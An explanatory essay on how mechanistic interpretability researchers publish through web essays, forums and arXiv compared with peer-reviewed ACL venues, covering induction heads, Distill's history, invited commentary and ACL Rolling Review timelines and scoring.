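# Blog-first interpretability publishing and peer-reviewed NLP venues

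## What are the two ways of publishing interpretability research?

Interpretability research studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. Two groups do this research on language models, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and for years they published in different places. One group calls its work mechanistic interpretability. It looks for the parts of a model that compute a given behavior, and it has released many of its results as web essays, forum posts and preprints, sometimes without later submitting them to a conference. The other group developed within natural language processing (NLP), the academic field concerned with software that handles human language. It publishes mainly at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where anonymous reviewers judge a paper before publication.

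Many people now use "mechanistic interpretability" for any study of a model's internals, so "circuits research" is a clearer name for the search for the parts of a model that compute a behavior. "NLP interpretability" is a clearer name for the tradition that publishes at ACL venues.

### An example: the induction head

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it tends to continue with "sat on the mat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) attributes this repetition to a pair of attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has many attention heads arranged in layers.

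The pair works in two steps. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "sat" now contains information about "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to the position of "sat" because of that information and makes "sat" more likely as the next token. More generally, after A B … A the model predicts B. The rule holds for any A and B, so the study tests for it on random tokens repeated in the same order, where no memorized phrase could help. The mechanism needs two layers because a single head compares two positions using only what those positions contain. It has no information about what preceded the earlier position unless another head has already written it there. The one-layer models in the study never formed induction heads, except when the architecture was altered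 to supply the missing information.

The two heads together form a circuit, which is a small set of connected components that researchers claim carries out one behavior. A proposed circuit's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the full model does.

Researchers can test such a claim by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's output to see how the model's behavior changes. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, each time setting one head's contribution to zero, to find out whether induction heads explain in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. That gain jumped early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), during the same narrow window when induction heads formed. In small attention-only models, ablating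 the induction heads removed almost all of the gain. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models, and rated their evidence for the full claim in those models as "medium, correlational".

Activation patching is a gentler operation that replaces a component's activation (the numbers it produces on a given input) in one run with its activation from another. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and "The cat lay on the mat. The cat", then insert the induction head's output from the "lay" run into the "sat" run at the same position. If the model's prediction shifts toward "lay", that head was carrying the answer. Researchers often measure this shift with the logit difference, here the model's score for "sat" minus its score for "lay", which should fall if the patch works. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history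 of the two research communities, Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues first applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

### Four kinds of outlet

The induction-heads study first appeared in March 2022 as an interactive web essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic's interpretability team has published since December 2021. The team decides what goes on the site. Readers of the essay can move a cursor over a passage to see which earlier tokens an attention head attends to.

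"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" was published with comments from several invited researchers who were already studying induction heads. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported a replication in two-layer models. He replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealized one and measured how much of the damage from ablating the head this undid. The replacement undid 99% of the damage for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact A B … A matches) recovered about 65%, and adding a longer pattern recovered another 10%. The textbook description therefore covers most, but clearly not all, of what the induction head did in those models. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of publicly available models. These were substantial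 checks by named researchers, but the paper's own authors chose who would make them.

A web essay's published record is the page itself. The page for Olsson and colleagues' study includes a log of changes made after publication and a ready-made citation that lists the Transformer Circuits Thread as the journal. They also put the study on arXiv in September 2022, six months after the web version.

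The main venue for forum posts is the Alignment Forum, a moderated site launched in 2018 for research on making powerful AI systems act in line with human values. It shares its code and database with LessWrong, a broader discussion site. According to the forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, some 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's posts. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to become a member. Everyone else could submit a post and wait, perhaps a few days, for a decision, or publish on LessWrong, where a member or administrator might promote it. After that, readers check the post by voting and commenting. The forum's team described this rating by readers as "peer review", in quotation marks, and hoped the site would serve as the field's archive and library. Comments stay online beneath the post, so later readers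 can see objections alongside the claims. But nobody is assigned to read a post, so it goes unchecked if no careful reader comes across it.

arXiv, the public repository for scientific papers, screens preprints lightly. A first-time author needs an endorsement, and the endorser only has to confirm that the paper suits the subject area. For years an email address at a known university or research institution was usually enough. According to arXiv's *latest news* page, that practice ended on January 21, 2026. The Next Web reports that an established author must now endorse the newcomer, a rule meant to curb floods of machine-written submissions. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees then check the paper's scope, form and scholarly interest. They can decline a paper, but they do not referee it or give feedback. Of the three unreviewed outlets, arXiv keeps the most lasting record. Once announced,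 a paper becomes part of the permanent scholarly record, and its authors can add corrected versions but cannot simply take it down.

Anyone can submit to a peer-reviewed venue, where strangers check the work. Under the 2026 rules of BlackboxNLP, the ACL community's workshop on interpretability, an archival paper runs to eight pages plus references, reports completed and unpublished work, and omits its authors' names. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. An accepted paper goes into the ACL Anthology, the association's permanent online collection, and cannot appear in another venue. The workshop also takes two-page abstracts on unfinished or previously published work, which skip double-blind review and stay out of the proceedings. In 2023 the organizers accepted 29 full papers and 17 such abstracts from 66 submissions, according to the preface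 to that year's proceedings (Belinkov, Hao and colleagues, 2023).

Interpretability papers can also be peer reviewed outside ACL venues, at the large machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. These conferences have their own reviewers and conventions, and most circuits papers submitted for peer review went to them. A later study of how induction heads form, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, appeared at ICML in 2024. A peer-reviewed circuits paper may therefore never have had a reviewer from NLP interpretability. The outlets also overlap, since the same result can appear first as a forum post, then on arXiv and finally in conference proceedings.

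### How the two communities formed

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing focused analyses of what neural networks had learned about grammar. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2018, and it quickly became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In 2020, ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience before then.

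Circuits research began with image models. In March 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI started the Circuits thread on Distill, an online journal of interactive articles. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier and were drawing heavy criticism at the time. The thread ran until April 2021, and Distill stopped publishing the same year. Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic, where they started the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021 and began studying language models.

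The search for circuits was new to people who studied image classifiers, but when it moved to language models, it continued work that NLP researchers had been doing for years. They had linked behavior to particular neurons, layers and attention heads, sometimes with causal tests. The newcomers often came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, and many joined because they believed that advanced AI threatened human survival and that understanding models might reduce the danger.

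According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most circuits work before mid-2023 appeared on blogs and forums, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. It rarely reached arXiv or an academic venue. Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities, though the forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* also gives arguments for publishing, including that authors work harder to make their findings robust when they expect to publish. Many NLP researchers did not know that this community existed, and circuits researchers may have taken NLP researchers' silence on the forums as a lack of interest.

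Both historians come from NLP interpretability, and their account includes their own earlier papers in the NLP literature. They did consult the circuits community, and thank Olah and Neel Nanda, a leading circuits researcher, for discussion. Still, they give no count of posts and papers to support "most", and no survey to support their claims about what NLP researchers knew. They also classify papers by the lead authors' background rather than by method. A paper counts as circuits work if those authors entered through the mechanistic interpretability or alignment community, and as NLP work if they have close ties to the ACL community. The account is best read as informed testimony about two social networks. The induction-heads study, on arXiv by September 2022, is one exception to the pattern they describe.

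The first self-described mechanistic interpretability papers at a major academic conference appeared at ICLR in 2023, according to the slides for a talk that Saphra and Wiegreffe gave on their history. Contact between the two communities caused friction, including public complaints that circuits researchers had overlooked earlier NLP work. That year, Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called on Twitter for circuits researchers to submit to ACL venues. He wrote that even for those who disagreed with other approaches, "engagement through common conferences would help the community grow".

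At BlackboxNLP in Singapore on December 7, 2023, the organizers put circuits researchers on a panel about mechanistic interpretability, where they discussed the divide. Nanda conceded that his community's new interest in peer review had not extended to specialized NLP venues. There were exceptions, including a paper Nanda co-authored in that year's BlackboxNLP proceedings. One deterrent had been ACL's restrictions on preprints, which have since been lifted. A year later, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in their slides that circuits researchers still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite the outreach.

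By 2026 the two ways of publishing are harder to tell apart. NLP researchers now use the "mechanistic" label, partly to show that they are following the discussion and partly because students and funders look for it. In BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), entrants competed at locating circuits, using a test set named the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The organizers of BlackboxNLP's 2026 reproducibility challenge cite two LessWrong posts alongside conference papers. One, by Wes Gurnee, is about errors made by sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sparse combination of features that people may be able to interpret.

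Mechanistic interpretability researchers also publish in peer-reviewed NLP venues. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026), which is addressed to their community, appeared in the main proceedings of ACL 2026. Fazl Barez, a coauthor, had helped organize the community's workshop at ICML in 2024. The paper proposes a platform where researchers could post critiques, replications and negative results on a paper at any time, as a complement to peer review. This would give a reviewed paper something like a forum's comment section.

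The separate meetings continue. In an April announcement to subscribers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited work at any stage for its July meeting in Seoul, which would have no archival proceedings.

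## Why did circuits researchers publish on their own websites?

Some circuits researchers had run a journal before they published on their own websites. Chris Olah was an editor of Distill, which published the first Circuits thread, and in July 2021 he helped write the essay in which the editors explained why they were stopping. Anthropic's team started the Transformer Circuits Thread five months later. The essay does not mention Anthropic, but it explains why Olah had come to prefer self-publication shortly before he began publishing that way.

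### Distill as a reviewed journal

Distill's founders thought explanations, visualizations and interactive articles were valuable, but that institutions held this work back by not treating it as real scientific publication. They expected that if a journal published it, researchers could get the usual academic credit and more people would produce it.

Distill's founders gave it a journal's rules when they formally launched it in 2017. Its editors said in an update that they would consider only articles substantially different from anything formally published elsewhere (Distill, 2018). They also did not want anyone to mistake a Distill article for the "accompanying blog post" of an arXiv paper.

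Each article had its own repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Reviewers commented in the issue tracker, the page programmers use to report bugs. Readers could later follow the exchange, compare versions and send in corrections. Some articles also linked to notebooks, pages of code that a reader can run in a browser to redraw a diagram or try a new experiment. By August 2018 more than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3% of those who had viewed those articles.

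The journal stayed very small. By then it had published 12 papers, with an average of 23 citations each. That average would have placed it in the top 2% of indexed journals, though the editors admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes little can more easily publish only papers with impact. They gave no count of submissions, so the update does not yield an acceptance rate. (The 59 submissions they mention were entries for a prize.)

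Few researchers had the design skills to make an interactive article for Distill, so its editors, all volunteers with research jobs, helped them learn those skills or make up for lacking them. This could take 20 to 80 hours per article, and some authors still got a slow and indecisive review. The editors often knew the authors socially, so they had to find outside acting editors to handle the conflicts of interest. They also worried that Distill's standards led researchers to hold back early results.

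### Why the editors gave up

In the 2021 essay announcing a pause of at least a year, Distill's editors wrote that they no longer believed a journal's name made much difference to institutions. The more liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and a journal's name did not persuade the conservative ones. In the editors' view, researchers did not make interactive articles because the work was laborious and required an unusual mix of scientific and design skill. The editors offered no survey or hiring data, so these claims rest on their judgment after four years of running the journal.

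Mentoring had also become a problem. The editors had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, and their advice often came too late to change an article's foundations. After championing an author for weeks, an editor had to accept or reject the article, which was hard for both of them. Some authors offered their editor co-authorship, which was fair given the work but would have disqualified the editor from making an independent decision.

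Few people wanted to write in Distill's format, and many of those who did were its editors, so a noticeable share of its papers came from its own team. Critics called the journal a vehicle for promoting its editors, even when a colleague at arm's length had made the editorial decision. The editors thought these articles were among the best things about Distill, but they held several back to avoid the appearance of corruption.

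In the essay, the editors also accepted that peer review can catch errors and results that do not reproduce, and save readers time by filtering out weak papers. It can give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere and push rival groups to answer each other's criticism. Double-blind review may also make publishing fairer. But the editors doubted whether a journal is an efficient way to get these benefits. They argued that most papers are read by the same handful of researchers who would review them, and that it was unclear how many errors reviewers catch.

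Circuits researchers thought informal review worked better than formal review. Authors who ask colleagues for comments are motivated to organize the process quickly, and the colleagues want to help someone they know. In formal review, authors have the most at stake but little control over the process, and overworked reviewers gain nothing by hurrying. Self-publication is also fast, allows any format and doesn't require a paper to fit a journal's scope. The editors expected self-publication to suit most articles, though they thought a central body would still be useful for a few.

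### The 2019 discussion article

Their best evidence about reviewers came from an experiment Distill had run two years earlier. On May 6, 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues posted a paper on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. They proposed that classifiers make these mistakes by relying on "non-robust features", patterns that people cannot see but that help predict what an image shows.

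In one test, the researchers altered images to fool a classifier, relabeled each image with the first classifier's wrong answer, and trained a second classifier on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, but the second classifier did well on ordinary, correctly labeled images. This suggested that the invisible alterations contained real information about what things look like.

Distill published six comments on the paper that August, with the authors' replies. Olah and Ludwig Schubert organized the exchange. They chose some commenters for their existing work on the results and others for their expertise. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that some commenters spent weeks repeating and extending the experiments. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially skeptical, independently rebuilt the relabeling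 experiment and found that it worked. No commenter reported a failed replication. The authors had released their code, models and data, which helped.

The comments also narrowed the claims. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that ordinary, robust features had leaked into the altered images and could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in one version of the test. He found no evidence of leakage in a second version, which the authors had designed to prevent it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new classifier learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are plain defects.

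Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples can never be bugs, which readers could easily infer from the paper's title, or that the data alone produces them. They promised to make these two "non-claims" explicit in the paper.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also went through review at NeurIPS, which allows a comparison of the two kinds of scrutiny. Three reviewers praised its originality or creativity and asked sensible questions. One complained that readers had to search the appendices for essential definitions, and asked whether some training methods might tend to produce non-robust features, a question close to the second non-claim. Another asked how much the relabeling result depended on the strength of the alterations. None of the three mentioned running an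 experiment, whereas Nakkiran had tried many variants and settings of the relabeling test and found that the effect survived. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the reviewers agreed early on the paper's merits.

The commenters clearly did more work, but they were a select group discussing an already controversial paper, and they got a signed publication for it. A conference also has to find reviewers for papers nobody has heard of. Distill's editors proposed concentrating review on controversial and important papers, where they had seen people willing to make the effort. That could well catch more of the errors that matter, though it would do little for an unknown author whose paper has errors nobody has noticed. The commenters also had no power to reject the paper, which only NeurIPS could do.

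### What a web essay can show

Self-publication also let researchers keep the interactive format, which Anthropic's team still uses. In July 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread published the essay *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). It borrows from a neuroscientific theory in which information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many specialized brain processes can access. Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude has a small set of internal representations with a similar role, made up of concepts the model is ready to put into words.

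They find these concepts with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each layer, a model's state at a given token is a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how a tiny change in those numbers would affect the model's final state at that token and every later one, then averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer. Multiplying a state by its layer's matrix and applying the model's normal output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that state disposes the model to say, now or later.

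This produces a separate ranked list for every token at every layer, which is too much to print. One interactive figure shows these lists for a prompt that asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The reader can move a cursor over a table of top-ranked words, open the full list at any position or layer, and pick a word to see how its rank changes across the table. "Halfway" and "done" rank highly as the model counts, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer.

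A PDF could show the cells where "halfway" appears, but readers would have to trust that the authors had chosen typical ones. On the web page, readers can also look at the neighboring cells. This is useful because the authors concede that some lists make no sense to them and that they have not systematically measured how often this happens.

Still, the authors chose the prompts, and outsiders cannot run the lens on Claude because Anthropic does not release the model. Anthropic's summary post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), links to code and to a demonstration on models with public weights. Readers can use these to test the method, but not to check the particular readings from Claude.

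### Invited commentary on the 2026 essay

Anthropic published invited commentary alongside the essay, as it had done with the induction-heads study. The collection, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), contains contributions from two neuroscientists, four researchers who study the possibility of AI consciousness, and Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

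Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the essay. In May and June, they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of its authors while the work was still changing, partly in response to their queries. In their first draft, they objected that the team had not shown "ignition", the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They also questioned an estimate that about 25 concepts could be active at once, since human working memory holds three or four. The team later added analyses that addressed both points, as it might have done after a good referee's report. Given ambiguous input, the model's early layers represented the ambiguity and later ones quickly converged on one reading. The 25 or so concepts formed roughly six coherent ideas.

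Nanda worked from an advance draft. He and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights, and he reports that the core claims replicated. The tests with several languages and with typos worked, though those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or the weaker model. Anthropic's summary post features findings about Claude on both poetry and arithmetic.

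Another test used two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country that makes champagne. If the model first works out "France" and then "Paris", replacing "France" partway through should change the answer. In Claude, at the relevant layers, this worked better than replacing the answer, "Paris", directly. In Qwen, replacing the answer directly always worked better, so the test gave little evidence of a separate first step. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy.

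This was serious scrutiny that anyone can read, but the authors picked the commentators. Dehaene and Naccache, who called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research", were assessing evidence for a version of their own theory, and Nanda had co-authored earlier essays on the same site. The commentators could persuade the team to add an experiment, as a referee can, but they could not stop publication. At least one reader also tried the method without an invitation, and reproduced a small example on an open model in a Hugging Face post, *J-Space*.

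### The safety argument against publishing

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that some in the alignment community worried that publishing would speed up dangerous capabilities, citing a 2023 forum post by Hobbhahn and Chan. Hobbhahn and Chan are more cautious in the post itself. They write that there is no general answer to whether to publish, and that the decision depends mainly on how much a piece of work advances alignment compared with capabilities.

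The worry had some basis, since researchers behind a new language-model architecture had credited work on transformer internals, including the induction-heads study, as an inspiration. One forum writer concluded that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished and circulate in other ways, even though the new architectures would probably not speed up AI much. Others replied that interpretability deserved no special caution, and that researchers should withhold a result when they have a specific reason to think it dangerous.

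Supporters of publishing also argued that contact with academics would expose the work to better-informed criticism. Belinkov's 2023 criticism of a paper on controlling models through their internal representations gave this argument some support. He pointed to direct precedents and improved baselines missing from the paper. Readers who did not know the NLP literature were unlikely to have noticed these omissions.

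None of this explains why anyone would choose to publish on a public website. An engineer looking for ideas can read a web essay at least as easily as a conference paper. The safety argument explains the use of private Slack channels and invitation-only workshops much better than it explains the Transformer Circuits Thread.

### Distill's reasons and a company's site

Several of the editors' practical reasons apply even more strongly to Anthropic. A company can pay people to do the design work that wore out Distill's volunteers. Anthropic probably also cares less than a university does about whether an essay counts as a journal article, although its junior researchers may care if they later want academic jobs. Its team can publish when ready, at any length and in any format.

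Self-publishing also removes the conflict between mentoring an author and judging the work, because nobody has to reject anything. Readers lose something, though, because when Distill published a paper, someone who could have rejected it had chosen to accept it.

The complaint about editors' own articles is harder to apply to Anthropic's site. Distill worried about giving a false impression of independence, but nobody will mistake a site that Anthropic openly runs for an independent journal. The conflict of interest is greater, though. Distill could hand an editor's paper to a colleague at arm's length or an outside acting editor. Anthropic's researchers publish on their employer's site about a model their employer sells, and some of their findings, such as the J-lens exposing a model's hidden intentions, reflect well on the company's safety work.

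One of Distill's arguments counts against publishing on a company site such as the Transformer Circuits Thread. The editors valued a venue that was not associated with any one author, since people from other institutions might otherwise hesitate to collaborate. They recommended a separate website for each article, tied to no author or institution.

Informal review also depends on who the researchers know. Anthropic could get detailed comments from the originators of a leading theory of consciousness, and from a team able to replicate its work before publication. A graduate student who posts a circuit on a personal page may get no comments. A conference's assigned reviewers, even hurried ones, could be the only experts who read that student's paper closely.

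## How does each route work, and how long does it take?

Suppose a graduate student finds the circuit that a small public language model uses to close quotation marks. On July 6, 2026, she finishes a forum-style write-up with figures and code. She can post it and have readers the same week. If she also wants the result in the proceedings of a main ACL conference, the earliest one she can still submit to is in March 2027. She would spend most of those eight months waiting, but turning the write-up into a paper would also take weeks of work.

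### The forum post

A researcher can publish on LessWrong immediately, while approval on the Alignment Forum may take a few days. Neither site has a page limit, a template or required sections. If a commenter finds a mistake, she can correct the post the same day.

Forum authors value this speed. One researcher who had moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong called waiting for peer review, instead of getting it in comments, "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". A post gets this faster review only if people comment on it.

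### The arXiv preprint

Once an established author has endorsed the student, submitting is quick. She chooses a subject category (machine learning, or computation and language), uploads her files and waits for the moderators. One author with 28 papers on arXiv, none of them in computer science, usually needed less than 15 minutes per submission and had never had a delay.

Most of the work comes earlier, in turning a post into something that looks and reads like a paper. Few authors have timed this, but Issa Rice did when he and David Manheim converted his forum post into an arXiv paper. The post was about why people work on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal AI agent should reason. Rice guessed that he had spent less than 20 hours writing it, not counting earlier reading and thinking. He logged 89 hours on the conversion. Manheim estimated that he had put in another 20 to 60 hours,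 and was surprised that the total came to about 150.

Much of the time went into further writing, figures and citations, which Manheim considered real improvements. He saw no such value in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with margins and diagrams in LaTeX, the typesetting system most computer scientists use. In an earlier conversion, several people spent about a hundred hours extending, typesetting and polishing a post about how measures go wrong once people start optimizing for them.

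At 40 hours a week, 89 to 150 hours is roughly two to four weeks. Both papers were conceptual, and an experimental write-up that already has figures might take less time. At the slow end of that range, the student would have a paper by August 3.

arXiv may reject a submission. One LessWrong commenter suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a post that took less than 300 hours to create probably shouldn't go there. The commenter said moderators had reminded some professors that they would probably reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, however well formatted. Another researcher hired someone to convert a long series of posts on brain-like AI into a PDF, which arXiv rejected without giving a reason. He suggested several possible reasons, including the single-column layout, the casual tone with funny pictures, and an interdisciplinary subject without much mathematics.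 He put the PDF on OSF, another public repository.

### Neel Nanda's grokking study

Nanda had the same problem with one of the best-known circuits studies. In August 2022 he published a forum post on grokking, where a small network memorizes its training examples and then, much later in training, suddenly starts getting unseen examples right. He had worked out the algorithm that one such network learned for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (10 + 5 = 3).

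He first printed the post to a PDF and uploaded it. The moderators replied that arXiv does not accept this type of content, which they labeled "Blog post". Readers on LessWrong mostly blamed the formatting. One reported that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, apparently had a good impression of the content. Another pointed out that the post already had an introduction and a list of contributions, like an ordinary paper.

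Nanda was paying someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, and he tried again with the typeset version. arXiv rejected that too, this time without explanation. He gave up for the time being and said the episode was evidence that putting posts on arXiv isn't easy, though he thought it could still be worth the effort.

The second refusal suggests that formatting was only part of the problem. The typeset version may still have read like a blog post, or a different moderator may have decided differently. Another author styled a Word document to look like LaTeX and got it accepted without trouble.

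A rewritten paper appeared on arXiv in January 2023, about five months after the forum post, and at ICLR later that year. Its formal reviewers therefore came from a machine-learning conference rather than the ACL. Anyone could read the post in the meantime, so the refusals delayed the paper's entry into the academic record much more than they delayed access to the result.

### ACL Rolling Review

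The main ACL conferences share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Authors submit to a common pool, receive reviews, and then "commit" the paper to a particular conference, whose program chairs decide whether to accept it. ARR, like BlackboxNLP, requires long papers to be anonymous and allows them up to eight pages of content. The student must also anonymize any code repository she links to. She cannot send reviewers to her web page for details, and they do not have to read her appendices, so the eight pages must contain everything they need to judge the claim.

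ARR ran eight-week cycles from October 2022 to February 2025. ACL Rolling Review's *Dates and Venues* gives the current schedule, which has ten-week cycles, generally five a year. The change, which began in May 2025, allows more time for reviewing and for authors' replies. The student's paper is ready for the deadline of August 3, and she can aim for EACL, the conference of the association's European chapter. EACL published these dates for its 2027 meeting:

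| Step | Date | Days after submission |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | August 3, 2026 | 0 |
| Reviews due | September 7 | 35 |
| Authors respond | September 14–19 | 42–47 |
| Authors and reviewers discuss | September 20–24 | 48–52 |
| Meta-review | October 8 | 66 |
| Commitment to EACL | October 11 | 69 |
| Decision | November 12 | 101 |
| Final version due | November 26 | 115 |
| Conference | March 9–14, 2027 | 218–223 |

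Each paper gets at least three reviews, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*. The area chair, a more senior researcher who handles the paper, writes a meta-review giving an overall judgment. Only the authors and the people running the process see the reviews and meta-review.

The decision comes a little over three months after submission. The student then hands in her final version and waits for the conference, which meets about four months after the decision. ACL's main conference has a similar timetable. Its submission deadline is January 4, 2027, and its main sessions begin on August 20 (ACL, 2026).

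A paper that is ready on August 4 has missed the deadline and has to wait until October 12 for the next one. Authors with disappointing reviews receive their meta-review on October 8, which gives them four days to revise for the October cycle. The next deadline after that is in January. ARR also expects a point-by-point reply to every weakness and suggestion in the earlier reviews, so a serious revision in four days is unlikely. If the meta-review score is 1.5 out of 5, the authors are not allowed to resubmit in the next cycle.

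### What ACL reviewers score

The ACL 2023 organizers split the reviewer's recommendation into two scores, one for soundness and one for excitement, as Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki explain in *ACL’23 Peer Review Policies*. A sound paper states its claims clearly and supports them with evidence and argument. Excitement covers novelty, significance and interest to the community, and depends more on the reviewer's taste. The organizers suspected that reviewers would agree more often about soundness, and they wanted every paper to meet a minimum standard for it.

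ACL Rolling Review (ARR) still scores soundness and excitement separately, each from 1 to 5. A soundness score of 3 means the study gives enough support for its main claims, and a 4 means it gives enough support for all its claims. An excitement score of 4 means the reviewer would mention the paper to others or make an effort to see it presented. Reviewers give their recommendation in a third score, the overall assessment.

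The excitement score on the 2023 ACL review form also expressed a recommendation to accept or reject the paper. A reviewer who gave 4.5 "would fight for it to be accepted", and one who gave 1 would fight to have it rejected. The organizers acknowledged some confusion about what the scores meant. ARR has also changed the soundness label for a paper with insufficient support for some of its main claims, from "Borderline" in 2023 to "Poor" now.

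Separate scores for soundness and excitement could help the student. Suppose she has shown, on several hundred prompts, that ablating three attention heads stops one small model from closing quotation marks. A reviewer may find that result modest but well supported, and give the paper 4 for soundness and 2.5 for excitement. It would then have a fair chance at Findings, the ACL's companion publication for papers outside the main conference program, where the main criteria are soundness and reproducibility. If she claimed instead that language models in general close quotation marks this way, the paper would deserve a lower soundness score, because the same experiments would not support that claim.

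She also has to include a limitations section, which does not count toward the page limit. ACL 2023 required one, and ARR has required one since its December 2023 cycle. The organizers reject papers without one before review (desk rejection). Rogers and colleagues asked reviewers not to penalize authors for thinking seriously about limitations, because rewarding only positive statements encourages overclaiming.

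The other compulsory document is the Responsible NLP checklist. In the ACL 2023 version, authors who ran experiments had to state whether they had reported the size of their models, the total computing budget and the settings they had tried, and whether they had made clear if a result came from a single run, an average or the best of several runs. Other questions covered licenses, personal data and the pay of human annotators. ACL 2023 published the answers alongside accepted papers, and ACL resumed the practice in 2025. Since December 2024, authors have risked desk rejection if they misuse the checklist, for example by answering "yes" to questions that do not apply to their work.

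A checklist forces authors to disclose things that a forum post can leave out, though it cannot make a weak experiment strong. The student might well have written the same caveats on the forum in July, but she would not have had to.

### Papers without a benchmark score

Many NLP papers propose a system and report its score on a standard test, and some reviewers reject any paper that does not beat the state of the art (SOTA). This is a particular problem for interpretability. The student's paper explains something a model already does, so she has no higher score to report.

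The organizers have tried to stop reviewers from judging papers by whether they report state-of-the-art (SOTA) results. Under ACL Rolling Review's reviewer guidelines, "SOTA results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution". Lacking them is a weakness only if the authors claim to have them. In 2023, Rogers and colleagues applied the same test to complex mathematics and told reviewers to ask what the field had learned.

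The guidelines list other shortcuts that could lead reviewers to reject a circuits paper. Reviewers should not reject a result because it is unsurprising or about a niche topic. If they call a method old, they have to name the earlier work. They may count a missing experiment against a paper only if the paper's claim depends on it.

Reviewers still use these shortcuts. They made up 24.3% of the problems authors reported with their reviews at ACL 2023, two years after ARR added warnings about them to its guidelines. Since October 2024, ARR authors have been able to report such problems to the area chair. In May 2026, ARR extended an optional review-checking tool to look for 10 of the 17 listed shortcuts, including the demand for a record score, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026).

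### A new hurdle for outsiders

From October 2026, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) will cap submissions at the number its reviewers can handle. It will guarantee a review only if the authors name a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or chair in that cycle and who vouches that the paper is ready for consideration at a top conference. Papers without such a volunteer will enter a lottery, and ARR will desk-reject those that lose. The organizers warn in *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* that they are still working out the details.

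This rule would apply to the student's next paper, but not to her August submission. The volunteer does not have to be an author and can cover at most two papers, for up to ten reviews. A group with experienced ACL reviewers will find a volunteer easily. Circuits researchers who have never published at an ACL venue may have to persuade an outsider to read their paper, vouch for it and perhaps write five reviews, which is much more than arXiv requires of an endorser.

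### The anonymity period

Under the rules that applied until early 2024, the student's July post would have disqualified her August submission. From 2018, ACL treated a paper as no longer anonymous if its authors posted or updated a version under their own names during an "anonymity period". The period began one month before the submission deadline and lasted until the authors learned the decision or withdrew the paper. The policy defined a preprint as any unrefereed paper posted online, so a forum post with the same results would very probably have counted as one.

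With a deadline of August 3, the period would have started on July 3. A post on July 6 would have been three days late. To keep her chance at EACL, she would have had to hold the post back until November 12, more than four months after she finished it.

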